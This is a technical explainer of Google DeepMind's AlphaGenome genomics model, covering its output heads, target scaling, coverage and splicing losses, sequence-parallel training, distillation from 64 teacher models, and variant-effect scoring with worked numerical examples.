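Human and mouse DNA pass through the same trunk, except for the short species-specific lists that the network adds to the embeddings. Each head has a separate set of weights for each species, and alphagenome-pytorch selects the set that matches the input. Mouse data can therefore improve the filters and attention layers that human predictions use, while the weights for human liver remain independent of those for mouse liver.

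According to Google DeepMind, each of AlphaGenome 2's 15 output types has a fixed set of channels that all tissues and cell types share. For most output types, the channels represent technical variants of an assay. The user supplies the cell type as an input, so the head no longer needs a separate column of weights for each cell type.

### Putting tracks on a common scale

Read coverage can't be negative, but the result of a linear layer can. The heads for coverage and ChIP-seq tracks therefore apply the softplus function:

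softplus(x) = ln(1 + e^x)

The softplus function turns −3 into 0.05, 0 into 0.69 and 3 into 3.05, so large positive values hardly change and large negative values end up close to zero. The head then multiplies the result by a learned positive scale factor for each track.

The measured values also need adjusting, because a few very high peaks could otherwise dominate training. The program prepares each target in up to three steps:

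1. Divide the value by the average of the track's nonzero values across the genome.
2. For RNA-seq only, raise the result to the power 0.75.
3. If the result x is above 10, replace it with 2√(10x) − 10.

Suppose a DNase-seq track has a nonzero average of 0.5 and one base has a value of 20. Step 1 gives 40. DNase-seq skips step 2, and step 3 gives 2√400 − 10 = 30. This "soft clip" reduces high values without capping them. It joins smoothly to the unclipped range, since an input of 10 gives 10.

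RNA-seq values span a particularly wide range, and the extra step compresses them further. A value 16 times the track's average becomes 8. A value 256 times the average becomes 64 after step 2 and about 41 after step 3, so the 16-fold difference between the two values shrinks to about fivefold.

The head learns to predict these scaled values. When a user runs the model, the program reverses the steps to return predictions on the original scale. To undo the soft clip, it computes (x + 10)² / 40 for any prediction above 10. A prediction of 30 gives 40² / 40 = 40, and multiplying by the track's average of 0.5 restores the original 20.

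Although the clipping that stabilises training can be reversed, it can make the model underestimate tall peaks that it can't predict confidently. Suppose a scaled target is equally likely to be 0 or 40 before clipping, and nothing in the sequence shows which. After clipping, the possible targets are 0 and 30, so the network does best on average by predicting 15. Reversing the clipping turns 15 into 15.6, but the true average is 20.

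### Separate penalties for amount and shape

A coverage prediction can have the wrong total or the wrong distribution along the sequence. AlphaGenome follows Borzoi in penalising these errors separately.

The program divides each track into eight equal segments of 131,072 bp. For each segment, it computes:

loss = (P − T · ln P) / L + 5 · [−Σ t(i) · ln(p(i) / P)]

Here t(i) and p(i) are the target and predicted values at position i, T and P are their totals over the segment, and L is the number of positions (131,072 at single-base resolution and 1,024 in 128 bp bins).

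The Poisson term, before the plus sign, depends only on the totals and is lowest when P equals T. The multinomial term, in square brackets, depends on the share of the predicted total at each position and has a weight of 5, as in Borzoi.

Take a segment of only four positions, with targets of 0, 0, 6 and 2. This table gives the loss of two imperfect predictions above that of a perfect one, before the division by L and the weight of 5:

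| Prediction | Total | Extra Poisson loss | Extra multinomial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 4, 2 | 8 (correct) | 0 | 2.43 |
| 0, 0, 3, 1 | 4 (half the target) | 1.55 | 0 |

The blurred prediction in the top row has the correct total, so its Poisson penalty is zero. The prediction below it has exactly the right shape, with three quarters of the signal at the third position and one quarter at the fourth, but only half the signal. After weighting, the loss is 5 × 2.43 = 12.2 for the blurred prediction and 1.55 / 4 = 0.39 for the low one.

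In a real segment, L is much larger. The preprint's formula divides only the Poisson term by L, so an error in shape outweighs an error in amount by even more. The Poisson term is still necessary because it is the only part of this loss that corrects the overall level of a track. Doubling every prediction leaves the multinomial term unchanged.

The multinomial term treats each position as a separate category. As the documentation of bpnet-lite, a PyTorch version of BPNet, points out, this kind of loss penalizes signal one base away from its correct place as much as signal 100 bases away. This encourages the network to locate splice sites and binding sites exactly. The 128 bp loss penalizes small shifts less, since a peak that is off by one base usually stays in the same bin.

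Avsec and Latysheva computed the loss over eight segments because computing it over the whole megabase at once was numerically unstable, while smaller segments made the model less accurate.

### An extra loss for differences between tissues

The segment loss evaluates each track separately, so it never directly compares one tissue with another, such as liver with brain. For RNA-seq, a network can reduce the loss considerably by learning where the exons are and which genes are generally active, because both are similar across many tissues. Borzoi used the same kind of loss and predicted a gene's average expression much better than the differences in its expression between tissues.

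For RNA-seq, AlphaGenome adds a loss that compares each gene's coverage across tracks, an idea adapted from Decima, an earlier model that uses single-cell data. AlphaGenome sums the scaled coverage within each annotated gene in the window and divides by the gene's length, which gives one number per track for each gene. It then applies the Poisson and multinomial terms across the tracks instead of along the DNA. Genentech's *Custom loss functions* describes a similar loss that the user can apply in either direction.

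Suppose a gene's values are 8 in liver, 1 in brain and 1 in muscle. A model that predicts the average, 3.33, for all three tissues gets the total of 10 right, so it has no extra Poisson loss. But it gives liver a third of the total instead of 80%, which adds 4.6 to the multinomial term. The multinomial term again has a weight of 5, and the whole gene-level loss has a weight of 0.1, so the error adds 2.3 to the total loss.

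Avsec and colleagues report that predicting differences between cell types remains difficult even with the extra loss. They did not publish a comparison with a model trained without it, so it is unclear how much the loss helps.

### Squared errors for contact maps

The contact-map head takes the 512 by 512 pairwise grid and averages each cell with its mirror image. It then adds numbers specific to the species, rescales the result and applies GELU. Finally, a linear layer turns the 128 numbers in each cell into 28 predictions for human DNA, one for each contact map.

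Each target is the logarithm of how much two bins touch compared with other pairs the same distance apart. The loss is the average squared difference between predictions and targets, because the targets can be negative and a loss designed for counts would not suit them. If a pair's target is 1.1, meaning about three times the usual contact, and the model predicts 0.6, the squared error is 0.25. If the target is 0 and the model predicts 0.1, the squared error is 0.01.

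Squaring penalises one large error more than several small ones with the same sum. It also favours intermediate predictions when a feature's position is uncertain. If a loop with a value of 2 could lie in either of two neighbouring cells, predicting 1 in both gives a total squared error of 2, while predicting 2 in the wrong cell and 0 in the right one gives 8. Predicted maps can therefore look smoother than measured ones.

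### What earlier splicing models left out

A model of splicing can predict which bases are splice sites, how often the cell uses each site, and which donor the cell joins to which acceptor. Earlier models predicted only some of these.

| Model | Splice sites | Site usage | Junctions | RNA-seq coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpliceAI | Yes | No | No | No |
| Pangolin | Yes, but without separating donors from acceptors | Yes | No | No |
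| DeltaSplice | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Borzoi | Only indirectly, from coverage | No | No | Yes, in 32 bp bins |
| AlphaGenome | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at 1 bp |

Splam, another earlier model, predicts donor and acceptor probabilities but does not score junctions directly. Avsec and Latysheva therefore used the lower of the two probabilities as its junction score when comparing models' junction predictions.

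Predicting splice junctions matters because two mutations can weaken the same splice site with different consequences. If a mutation damages the acceptor at the start of exon 2, the cell may skip the whole exon or use another acceptor a few bases away, which changes only the exon's edge. A low score for the damaged site is consistent with both outcomes, but the two outcomes produce different junctions.

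### Predicting splice sites and their usage

The splice site head gives each base five scores, one for each label in the training data. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The cross-entropy loss for a base is −ln of the probability given to the correct label. At a true donor site, the loss is 0.11 if the model gives the donor label a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the probability is only 0.01.

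The usage head has a separate output for each strand in each tissue or cell type, 734 in total for human DNA. A sigmoid function keeps every prediction between 0 and 1. The loss, binary cross-entropy, is:

−u · ln p − (1 − u) · ln(1 − p)

Here u is the measured usage and p is the prediction. If the cell uses a site 75% of the time, the loss is lowest, at 0.56, when p is 0.75. Predicting 0.95 raises it to 0.79. Minimizing the loss therefore trains the head to predict how often a site is used, not just whether it is used.

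### The junction head

A junction depends on two bases, a donor and an acceptor, that may be hundreds of kilobases apart, so a linear layer that works on one base at a time can't predict it. There are far too many pairs of bases to compare, so the junction head considers at most 512 donors and 512 acceptors on each strand, or 262,144 pairs. Over both strands and the 367 human tissues and cell types, that makes up to 192 million predictions.

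The head works as follows:

1. **Shorten the embeddings.** A linear layer reduces the 1,536 numbers at each base to 512, according to the preprint. In alphagenome-pytorch, which loads Google DeepMind's released parameters, the shortened embedding has 768 numbers.
2. **Select the splice sites.** The head keeps only the embeddings at the donor and acceptor positions.
3. **Adjust for tissue.** It multiplies each number by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. Every tissue has its own scales and offsets, with separate sets for donors and acceptors, for the two strands and for the two species.
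4. **Add distance.** It rotates the embeddings with the same method as the transformer, using each site's position in bases. The result can then depend on the length of the intron.
5. **Compare the pairs.** For each pair, it multiplies the donor's numbers by the acceptor's, adds up the products and applies softplus. The result is the predicted count for that junction.

In a simplified example without the offsets and the rotation, suppose the donor at the end of exon 1 has the embedding (2, 1), the acceptor of exon 2 has (1, 2), and the acceptor of exon 3 has (1, 0). If all scales are 1 in liver, the donor's score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 with exon 2 and 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 with exon 3. Softplus converts these scores to 4.02 and 2.13, so about 65% of the predicted reads from this donor go to exon 2. Different scales in another tissue could change that percentage.

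Now suppose the brain scale for the second number is 0.2 for both donors and acceptors. The donor becomes (2, 0.2) and the acceptor of exon 2 becomes (1, 0.4), which lowers their score to 2.08. The score with exon 3 stays at 2. Only about 51% of the predicted reads now go to exon 2, so the head predicts more skipping in brain from the same DNA embeddings.

When the model trains on laboratory data, the program supplies the positions of the splice sites found by RNA-seq, so the junction head only has to learn which sites the cell joins and how often. For new sequence, those positions are unknown and have to come from another step. During distillation, for example, the program takes the 512 most probable sites from the teacher model's splice site head.

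### PSI5 and PSI3

Junction counts depend on how active a gene is as well as how the cell splices it. If the gene produces twice as much RNA, every count roughly doubles even though the splicing has not changed. Two ratios remove this effect:

PSI5(D, A) = n(D, A) / total reads from donor D to all acceptors

PSI3(D, A) = n(D, A) / total reads from all donors to acceptor A

Here n(D, A) is the number of reads that join donor D to acceptor A. PSI stands for "percent spliced in", although the values here run from 0 to 1. The donor is at the intron's 5′ end and the acceptor is at its 3′ end, so PSI5 is calculated for the donor and PSI3 for the acceptor.

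Consider again the gene in which the cell sometimes skips exon 2, and imagine a mutation that makes skipping much more common:

| Junction | Reads before | PSI5 | PSI3 | Reads after | PSI5 | PSI3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exon 1 to exon 2 | 30 | 0.75 | 1 | 4 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Exon 2 to exon 3 | 28 | 1 | 0.74 | 2 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Exon 1 to exon 3 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Before the mutation, 30 of the 40 reads from exon 1 go to exon 2, so PSI5 for that junction is 0.75. After the mutation, it is 4 / 40 = 0.10. For the junction from exon 2 to exon 3, PSI5 stays at 1 because the few reads that leave exon 2 still all go to exon 3, but PSI3 falls from 28 / 38 = 0.74 to 2 / 38 = 0.05. Both ratios are therefore needed to detect the change at both ends of the skipped exon.

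Avsec and colleagues report that AlphaGenome predicted this pattern for the four-letter deletion in *DLG1*: lower usage of the exon's splice site, loss of the junctions on either side, a new junction that bypasses the exon, and a sharp drop in RNA-seq coverage over it. The three heads that made these predictions (site usage, junctions and RNA-seq coverage) share a trunk, so their agreement is not independent evidence. The measured RNA, which is an independent check, also showed that the cell had skipped the exon.

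### The junction loss and the total loss

The junction loss combines the two ratios with the total counts at each site:

loss = 0.2 · (PSI5 term + PSI3 term) + 0.04 · (donor totals term + acceptor totals term)

The PSI5 and PSI3 terms are cross-entropies. Each multiplies a junction's measured count by −ln of its predicted ratio, then sums the results over the junctions. If the model predicts 20 reads for each of the three junctions in the gene before the mutation, it splits the reads from exon 1 equally between exon 2 and exon 3, but the measured split is 30 to 10. This adds 5.2 to the PSI5 term compared with a perfect prediction. The model also predicts an equal split at exon 3, where the measured split is 28 to 10, which adds 4.4 to the PSI3 term. After multiplying by the weight of 0.2, the two errors add 1.9 to the loss.

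(The example uses raw reads to keep the numbers simple. In training, the counts are the scaled targets described with the training data.)

Because the measured counts act as weights, an error at a junction with thousands of reads adds far more to the loss than the same error at a junction with few. This is reasonable, since ratios based on a handful of reads are unreliable, but it means that splicing in weakly expressed genes has less influence on training.

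The remaining two terms are Poisson losses on the total reads at each donor and each acceptor. The program first applies the soft clip to measured totals above 10, so a scaled total of 40 becomes 30. alphagenome-pytorch returns the predicted counts without reversing this clip. The counts are probably too low at the most heavily used sites, so they are safer to use as ratios than as amounts. Avsec and Latysheva also describe ratios as the main use of these counts.

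The total training loss is the sum of the losses from all the heads, with no further weights applied. Each modality's influence on the trunk therefore depends partly on the size of its loss, as well as on the weights inside the individual loss formulas.

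## Training on a full megabase, and distilling 64 models into one

Google DeepMind trained the first AlphaGenome in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns from laboratory measurements. In distillation, a new model, called the student, learns to reproduce the predictions of 64 pretrained models, called teachers. The student scores mutations. It has the same architecture as each teacher, so distillation replaces 64 models of 450 million parameters with one model of the same size.

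### Splitting one window across eight cores

The single-base layers need so much memory for a full megabase that Avsec and Latysheva split each window among eight cores of Google's TPU v3, a processor designed for neural networks. They call this sequence parallelism. The more common data parallelism gives each processor different examples, which does not help when a single example is too large for one processor.

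Each core handles 131,072 bp, an eighth of the window. (The preprint prints this length as 2^13, or 8,192, but eight pieces of that size would cover only 65,536 bp. The correct figure is 2^17.)

Cutting the sequence causes a problem for the convolutions, because a filter near a cut needs bases that another core holds. The cores could exchange values after every layer, but this would take a lot of communication. Instead, each core starts with a copy of the neighbouring DNA. For a core in the middle of the window, the encoder works like this:

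1. The core takes its own 131,072 bp plus 1,024 bp from each neighbour, 133,120 bp in all.
2. The encoder shortens this stretch to 1,040 positions of 128 bp.
3. The core discards the first eight and last eight positions, leaving 1,024. The eight cores together then hold the full 8,192.

The encoder's output for a 128 bp bin depends on 513 bp beyond each end of the bin. The 1,024 bp of DNA copied onto each side therefore includes all the outside sequence that affects the positions the core keeps. The copying adds 2,048 / 131,072, or about 1.6%, to the encoder's computation.

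The decoder uses the same method. Each core fetches eight positions from each neighbour, because the transformer has changed the encoder's embeddings. The core then restores single-base resolution and cuts 1,024 bp from each end. The decoder's output depends on about 760 bp of the transformer's grid on either side, so the same 1,024 bp overlap is enough.

The result differs slightly from what a single large processor would compute, because the cores calculate the variances for batch normalisation together and the copied stretches count twice. Avsec and Latysheva saw no practical effect on accuracy.

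Overlaps don't work for attention, because any position may use information from any other, so the cores have to exchange keys and values. In each block, each core then computes 67 million attention weights, an eighth of the total. To update its 64 rows of the pairwise grid, a core needs the other cores' keys but not their values.

After the decoder, the track heads work separately on each core's 131,072 bases. The coverage loss uses segments of the same length, so each core has the values it needs for its segment. The program then combines the gradients from all the cores.

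### Pretraining on measured tracks

Each training step uses 64 windows and therefore 512 cores. A TPU v3 chip has two cores, so this matches the Hugging Face model card, which lists 256 chips working in groups of four.

Data augmentation randomly alters the windows in two ways. First, it shifts each window left or right by up to 1,024 bp. This range spans a full 2,048 bp contact-map bin, so a promoter can fall anywhere within a bin and the model cannot rely on the position of the bin boundaries.

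Second, it replaces half of the windows with their reverse complement, which is the opposite strand read in its own direction. For example, AACG becomes CGTT. It also reverses the targets and swaps the tracks for the two strands. Many motifs work in either orientation, but the architecture does not force the network to treat the strands alike, so the network has to learn to do so from examples.

The optimiser, AdamW, turns gradients into parameter changes. It scales each parameter's change using running averages of that parameter's gradients and their squares. Avsec and Latysheva kept its default settings (β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.999 and ε = 10^−8).

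The learning rate, which controls the size of the changes, rises steadily from 0 to 0.004 over the first 5,000 steps. It then falls back to 0 over the remaining 10,000 steps t:

rate(t) = 0.004 · ½ · [1 + cos(π · (t − 5,000) / 10,000)]

The learning rate falls to 0.002 at step 10,000 and about 0.0006 at step 12,500. Starting low prevents large parameter changes while the gradients are still unreliable, and finishing low lets the parameters settle.

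A run of 15,000 steps takes about four hours, or roughly a second per step. It covers 960,000 windows, about a trillion bases in total. The human and mouse genomes together have fewer than 6 billion bases, so a model trained on both full genomes processes each base about 170 times on average.

With so much repetition, a model could memorise the measurements, including their noise. Weight decay and dropout discourage this. Weight decay, set at 0.4, shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. Dropout randomly sets 30% of the values at certain points in the transformer and pairwise blocks to zero, so the network cannot depend too heavily on any one value.

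Avsec and Latysheva fixed the number of training steps in advance, using validation data to balance accuracy on reference DNA against accuracy on mutations. The need for a balance suggests that the two peaked at different numbers of steps.

According to the June 2025 announcement by Avsec and Latysheva, training one model without distillation took half the compute budget of the original Enformer. At that rate, the 64 teachers together took about 32 times Enformer's budget.

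### Separate models for testing and teaching

The developers used this recipe to train two sets of models. The first set has one model for each of the four folds. The developers ran the final test of these models on held-out DNA only once, after they had finished choosing the data and training the models.

The second set is the 64 all-folds models, which are the teachers. Neither they nor the student distilled from them have held-out reference DNA. The published scores for predicting tracks therefore come from the fold-specific models, while the scores for predicting mutation effects come from the student.

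Every AlphaGenome teacher trained on all the data. *Multi-teacher knowledge distillation as an effective method for compressing ensembles* (2023) supports this choice, though its experiments tested classification models and did not involve genome tracks. Teachers trained on the full dataset were more accurate and produced a better student than teachers that each trained on a different part. They did so despite being more alike, even though variety among teachers can make their average more useful.

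### How distillation works

Averaging the predictions of several models, known as an ensemble, usually improves accuracy because some of their errors cancel out. The drawback is that a user has to run every model. Distillation moves this cost into training. Avsec and Latysheva used 64 Nvidia H100 processors (GPUs), each with a copy of the student and a different teacher, whose parameters stay frozen. Each step works as follows:

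1. **Choose a window.** Each GPU samples a megabase of human or mouse DNA and uses the reverse complement half the time.
2. **Mutate it.** The program replaces 4% of the bases, about 42,000, with letters chosen at random. It also adds small insertions, deletions and inversions of 1 to 20 bp. There is one of these per window on average, but about 37% of windows have none.
3. **Run the teacher.** The teacher predicts all the tracks for the mutated sequence.
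4. **Run the student.** The student makes predictions for the same sequence, and the program compares them with the teacher's, using the same loss functions as in pretraining.
5. **Update the student.** The program averages the gradients from all 64 GPUs and makes the same change to every copy of the student.

The laboratory measurements play no direct part in this stage. They could not serve as targets, because nobody has measured the mutated sequences.

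| | Pretraining | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Laboratory measurements | Teachers' predictions |
| Hardware | 512 TPU v3 cores | 64 H100 GPUs |
| Processors per window | 8 cores | 1 GPU |
| Windows per step | 64 | 64 |
| Steps | 15,000 | 250,000 |
| Time | About 4 hours per model | About 3 days |
| Highest learning rate | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Weight decay | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Dropout | 30% | 10% |

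The learning rate again rises over the first 5,000 steps, stays at 0.002 for 120,000 steps, and falls to zero over the last 125,000.

Weaker weight decay and dropout make sense here because memorisation is less of a risk. The random mutations make every window different, and the targets contain no fresh experimental noise.

### Why one teacher per GPU is enough

The usual baseline in *Multi-teacher knowledge distillation as an effective method for compressing ensembles* averages all the teachers' outputs for each example and trains the student on the average. For AlphaGenome, this would take 64 × 64 = 4,096 teacher runs per step, so it instead uses one teacher per GPU, which takes 64 runs.

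The shortcut works because the program averages the gradients. Let f(x) be the student's prediction for sequence x and t_k(x) the prediction of teacher k. The aim is to reduce the average loss over all the teachers:

L = average over x of [(1/64) · Σ_k loss(f(x), t_k(x))]

In each step, GPU k has its own sequence x_k, so the program computes:

g = (1/64) · Σ_k gradient of loss(f(x_k), t_k(x_k))

All the GPUs choose and mutate their sequences in the same way. No teacher gets a special kind of sequence, so g equals the gradient of L on average. In any one step, g is off by a random amount, but these errors tend to cancel over 250,000 steps.

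Reducing the average loss also moves the student towards the teachers' average prediction. Suppose the student predicts 0.5 for a cell in a contact map, while one teacher predicts 0.4 and another 0.8. The gradient of a squared error is 2 × (prediction − target), which is 0.2 for the first teacher and −0.6 for the second. Their average is −0.2, the same as the gradient for a single target of 0.6, the mean of the two teachers' predictions.

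The same holds for the Poisson, multinomial and cross-entropy losses, because they depend on the target only through terms proportional to it. (The soft clip on junction totals is a small exception.)

AlphaGenome's student model learns the average of its teachers' predictions but has no output for how much they vary. A distilled model can also learn to predict this variation, which gives users a measure of uncertainty. Avsec and colleagues note that estimates of certainty would make AlphaGenome's predictions easier to interpret.

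### One, four or 64 teachers

To test distillation, the developers pretrained 64 models on the first fold and distilled students from one, four or all 64 of them. They compared these students with ensembles of up to four pretrained models, repeating each experiment four times.

Students of 64 teachers performed about as well as ensembles of up to four models, and sometimes better. A student needs one run per sequence, while a four-model ensemble needs four. But the comparison stopped at four models, so it does not show how close a student comes to the full ensemble of 64.

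Distillation from a single teacher also helped on some tasks: predicting which variants affect chromatin accessibility, which rare variants coincide with abnormal splicing, and whether an eQTL raises or lowers a gene's expression. Averaging several teachers cannot explain this improvement. But the student also trains on mutated sequences, for about 17 times as many steps as its teacher, and with weaker dropout and weight decay. Any of these differences could have contributed.

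Avsec and colleagues tested one of them by distilling without the random mutations. The Nature paper gives the resulting changes in score:

| Task | Change without mutations |
|---|---|
| Predicting whether an eQTL raises or lowers expression | −0.06 |
| Distinguishing eQTLs from other variants | −0.01 |
| Distinguishing variants that affect splicing from other variants | −0.01 |
| Finding rare variants that coincide with abnormal splicing | −0.015 |

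The first drop, from leaving out the mutations, is about as large as AlphaGenome's lead over Borzoi on that task, where the published AlphaGenome has an AUC of 0.80 and Borzoi has 0.75 (guessing gives 0.5). The comparison is rough because the students in the ablation are not the published model. The last drop is also large relative to the scores on its task, since the published model scores only 0.22 there without extra training.

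Distillation also seems to make the student more consistent between strands. Averaging a pretrained model's predictions for a sequence and its reverse complement generally improved its scores. Avsec and Latysheva found no consistent improvement for the distilled model, so users gain little from running it on both strands.

### Why mutated inputs may help

In pretraining, all the teachers learn to match roughly the same measured values for the reference sequence. For a mutated sequence they have to extrapolate, and they may do so differently. In this invented example, four teachers predict a gene's RNA:

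| Teacher | Reference | Mutated | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 92 | −8 |
| 2 | 101 | 97 | −4 |
| 3 | 99 | 85 | −14 |
| 4 | 100 | 102 | +2 |
| **Average** | **100** | **94** | **−6** |

If the true effect is a decrease, teacher 4 predicts the wrong direction, but averaging the teachers' predictions gives the right one. A student trained only on reference DNA would learn that the gene produces about 100 units, which it could have learned from any one teacher. Training on mutated DNA teaches it the average where the teachers disagree. This may be why leaving out the mutations had the largest effect on predicting the direction of eQTLs, though the ablation does not test this explanation.

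If a quarter of the random replacements match the original letter, the mutations change only about 3% of bases. A 10-letter motif then has a 26% chance of containing at least one change. During distillation, the student trains on each part of the genome almost 3,000 times, with a different set of motifs damaged each time, so it can learn how the teachers' predictions depend on each motif.

The mutated training windows still differ from the inputs the model is given in use. Two people's genomes typically differ at about one base in a thousand, a much lower rate than in the mutated windows, and a test of a single mutation leaves the rest of the window intact. The student never trains on intact reference windows, but the benchmark results show that it still works on them.

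### Learning from two genomes

Adam Kosiorek, one of AlphaGenome's developers, writes in the abstract of a 2026 keynote talk that the model trains on "just two i.i.d. examples", the human and mouse reference genomes. Examples are i.i.d., or "independent and identically distributed", when they are drawn separately from the same source.

The 960,000 windows in a pretraining run are far from independent, because they come repeatedly from the same two genomes and overlap heavily. For example, the megabase windows centred on two adjacent 196 kb training intervals share about 81% of their DNA.

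This limits some kinds of learning more than others. One genome contains many thousands of splice sites and copies of common motifs, all in different surroundings, so the model gets plenty of examples of local patterns. That helps explain why the fold-specific models can predict tracks for DNA left out of their training. But with only one reference genome per species, the training data have no examples of the same gene with and without a change to one of its enhancers. The mouse genome often has a related gene, but so much else differs between the species that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one change.

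Distillation gives the student millions of new sequences but no new measurements. It can cancel out errors that differ between teachers, but not errors they all share. If all 64 teachers underestimate the effect of an enhancer 200 kb from its gene, the student will learn to underestimate it too.

Correcting such errors requires real measurements of altered DNA. Avsec and colleagues suggest that laboratories should perturb non-coding regulatory elements on a large scale. This would provide measured responses, whereas distillation provides only the teachers' predictions. Kosiorek's abstract also mentions the need for a joint model of sequence and function, which could presumably learn from the many genomes that laboratories have sequenced but not studied with these assays.

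## Scoring mutations, and the results published in June 2025 and January 2026

Scoring one mutation involves two complete sets of predictions, one for the original sequence and one for the mutated sequence, each with more than 2.5 billion values. To rank thousands of mutations, a researcher needs a single number for each effect of interest. Avsec and Latysheva recommend 19 "scorers" for the first AlphaGenome, each a fixed calculation for one kind of measurement. Most scorers reduce the predictions in a limited region of the window to one value for each sequence, then compare the two values.

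| Measurement | Region | Score | Shows direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNase-seq, ATAC-seq, CAGE, PRO-cap, transcription factor binding | 501 bp centred on the mutation | Log ratio of summed signal | Yes |
| Histone marks | 2,001 bp centred on the mutation | Log ratio of summed signal | Yes |
| Gene expression (RNA-seq) | All exons of one gene | Log ratio of mean coverage | Yes |
| Splice sites and their usage | One gene, including introns | Largest absolute difference at any base | No |
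| Splice junctions | Splice sites of one gene | Largest absolute log ratio at any junction | No |
| Contact maps | Pairs that include the mutation's bin | Mean absolute difference | No |

Each score uses the region where the effect should appear. A mutation that damages a transcription factor's motif changes accessibility at the motif, but its effect on expression appears at the exons of a gene that may be hundreds of kilobases away. The narrow window for accessibility excludes noise from the rest of the megabase, but it also excludes any change in accessibility at a second enhancer 5 kb away.

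### Scores for accessibility and expression

For accessibility, Google DeepMind's *How variant scoring works*, which documents AlphaGenome 2, gives this formula:

score = log2[(sum(ALT) + 1) / (sum(REF) + 1)]

REF and ALT are the predictions for the reference and mutated sequences. If the predicted DNase-seq signal over the 501 bp adds up to 300 for the reference sequence and 450 for the mutated one, the score is log2(451 / 301) = 0.58. Doubling the signal gives a score of about 1, and halving it gives about −1. The preprint describes the same calculation but doesn't specify the added constant.

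Insertions and deletions shift every later base, so the two tracks no longer line up. To realign them, the software reduces an inserted stretch to its highest predicted value and counts deleted bases as zero in the mutated track.

The expression score uses the natural logarithm of the average coverage over a gene's exons:

score = ln[mean(ALT) + 0.001] − ln[mean(REF) + 0.001]

Take an invented gene with two exons, one of 100 bases and one of 300:

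1. For the reference sequence, the model predicts a coverage of 8 over the short exon and 4 over the long one. The mean is (100 × 8 + 300 × 4) / 400 = 5.
2. For the mutated sequence, it predicts 2 and 0.8. The mean is (100 × 2 + 300 × 0.8) / 400 = 1.1.
3. The score is ln(1.101) − ln(5.001) = −1.51.

Since e^−1.51 is 0.22, this score means the gene's predicted RNA falls to 22% of its original level. The constant of 0.001 matters only for genes that are almost silent. For example, doubling mean coverage from 0.0001 to 0.0002 scores 0.09, instead of the 0.69 it would score without the constant.

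A real variant with almost the same score lies near the gene *APOL4*, where some people have a C in place of an A. In colon tissue, AlphaGenome's score for this change is −1.52, and people with the C do have less *APOL4* RNA. The change appears to damage a splice donor motif, which would produce a faulty RNA. The expression score can therefore reflect a splicing defect without identifying it as the cause.

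The software computes a score for every gene in every RNA-seq track if the whole gene fits inside the window, so a gene longer than 1 Mb never gets an expression score.

### Scores for splicing

A mutation can create a splice site that no training sample contained. Before scoring junctions, the program therefore combines the sites found by RNA-seq with those the model predicts in the reference and mutated sequences. It keeps at most 256 donor or acceptor sites and uses the same list for both sequences, so a new site has a low predicted count in the reference and a higher one after the mutation.

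Avsec and Latysheva also add the three splicing scores together into a composite. The gene in which a mutation makes the cell skip exon 2 shows how this works, if its read counts now stand for predictions. Reads from exon 2 to exon 3 fall from 28 to 2, the largest change at any junction, and |ln(2 / 28)| = 2.64. The largest change in site usage is at the donor of exon 2, from 0.74 to 0.05, or 0.68 before rounding. Suppose the largest change in splice site probability is 0.5. Junction scores typically run up to about 5 and the others only up to 1, so the program divides the junction score by 5:

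composite = 2.64 / 5 + 0.68 + 0.5 = 1.71

The composite score has no sign, so a mutation that adds an exon can score the same as one that removes an exon. The user has to look at the predicted junctions to tell them apart.

### Quantile scores

A raw score of 0.5 may be extreme in one track and ordinary in another. To put all tracks on one scale, Avsec and Latysheva ran the 19 scorers on 348,126 single-letter variants from chromosome 22, each with a frequency above 1% in at least one ancestry group in gnomAD, a database of human genetic variation. They chose common variants because natural selection tends to keep very harmful variants rare. The program stores the distribution of these scores for each combination of scorer and track, and gives a new variant a quantile score based on its rank in that distribution.

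For scores with a direction, the formula is 2q − 1, where q is the share of background scores below the new one. A raw score above 99.5% of the background becomes 2 × 0.995 − 1 = 0.99, and one above 0.1% of the background becomes −0.998. The *APOL4* variant has a quantile score of −1.00 after rounding. The program keeps q at or above 0.00001 because about 350,000 variants can't support a finer ranking.

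A quantile score measures how unusual a prediction is, not the probability of disease or the size of an effect. Most common variants probably change the predictions very little, so a small raw score can have an extreme quantile. *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth*, an outside preprint from July 2026, points out that AlphaGenome has no calibrated threshold for effect size, so users set their own cut-offs on raw scores. Quantiles don't solve this problem, because within a track they rank variants in the same order as the raw scores. If raw scores are not comparable between two places in the genome, the quantiles are not either.

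Avsec and colleagues tested quantile cut-offs on 338 variants linked to single-gene disorders, 1,140 linked to complex traits, and matched controls. High cut-offs picked out the disorder and trait variants at a much higher rate than the controls, but missed most of the disorder and trait variants, particularly those for complex traits.

### What the developers tuned on validation chromosomes

A scorer involves many choices, such as the width of the window and whether to sum or average the signal. Someone who tries enough combinations on one benchmark will find one that does well partly by luck. The developers therefore designed the scorers using variants on the validation chromosomes (all except Y and the test chromosomes) and took the final results from variants on eight test chromosomes (3, 6, 9, 12, 16, 18, 19 and 21).

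They also used the validation chromosomes to choose stand-ins for missing cell types. For variants that affect accessibility in microglia, the immune cells of the brain, the best AlphaGenome track was DNase-seq from another kind of macrophage. For the smooth muscle of coronary arteries, it was ATAC-seq from the left atrium of the heart. They picked Borzoi's tracks the same way, which keeps that comparison fair.

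The split keeps the test chromosomes out of the scoring choices only, because the student model's teachers had trained on every chromosome. The *APOL4* variant and the *TAL1* mutations lie on validation chromosomes, so they are illustrations rather than test results.

### Predicting tracks on unseen DNA

Avsec and colleagues report most comparisons as a relative improvement:

relative improvement = 100 × (A − C) / (C − R)

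A is AlphaGenome's score, C is the competing model's score and R is the score of random guessing. For example, one test concerns genes whose RNA can end at more than one place. AlphaGenome's predictions of how often the cell uses each end had a correlation of 0.894 with the measurements, compared with 0.790 for Borzoi. Random guessing gives a correlation of 0, so the improvement is 100 × 0.104 / 0.790, or about 13%.

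The fold-specific models beat the best outside model on 22 of 24 track tests. The size of the lead varied greatly:

| Test | Compared with | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Contact maps | Orca | 6.3% |
| Differences in contact maps between two cell types | Orca | 42.3% |
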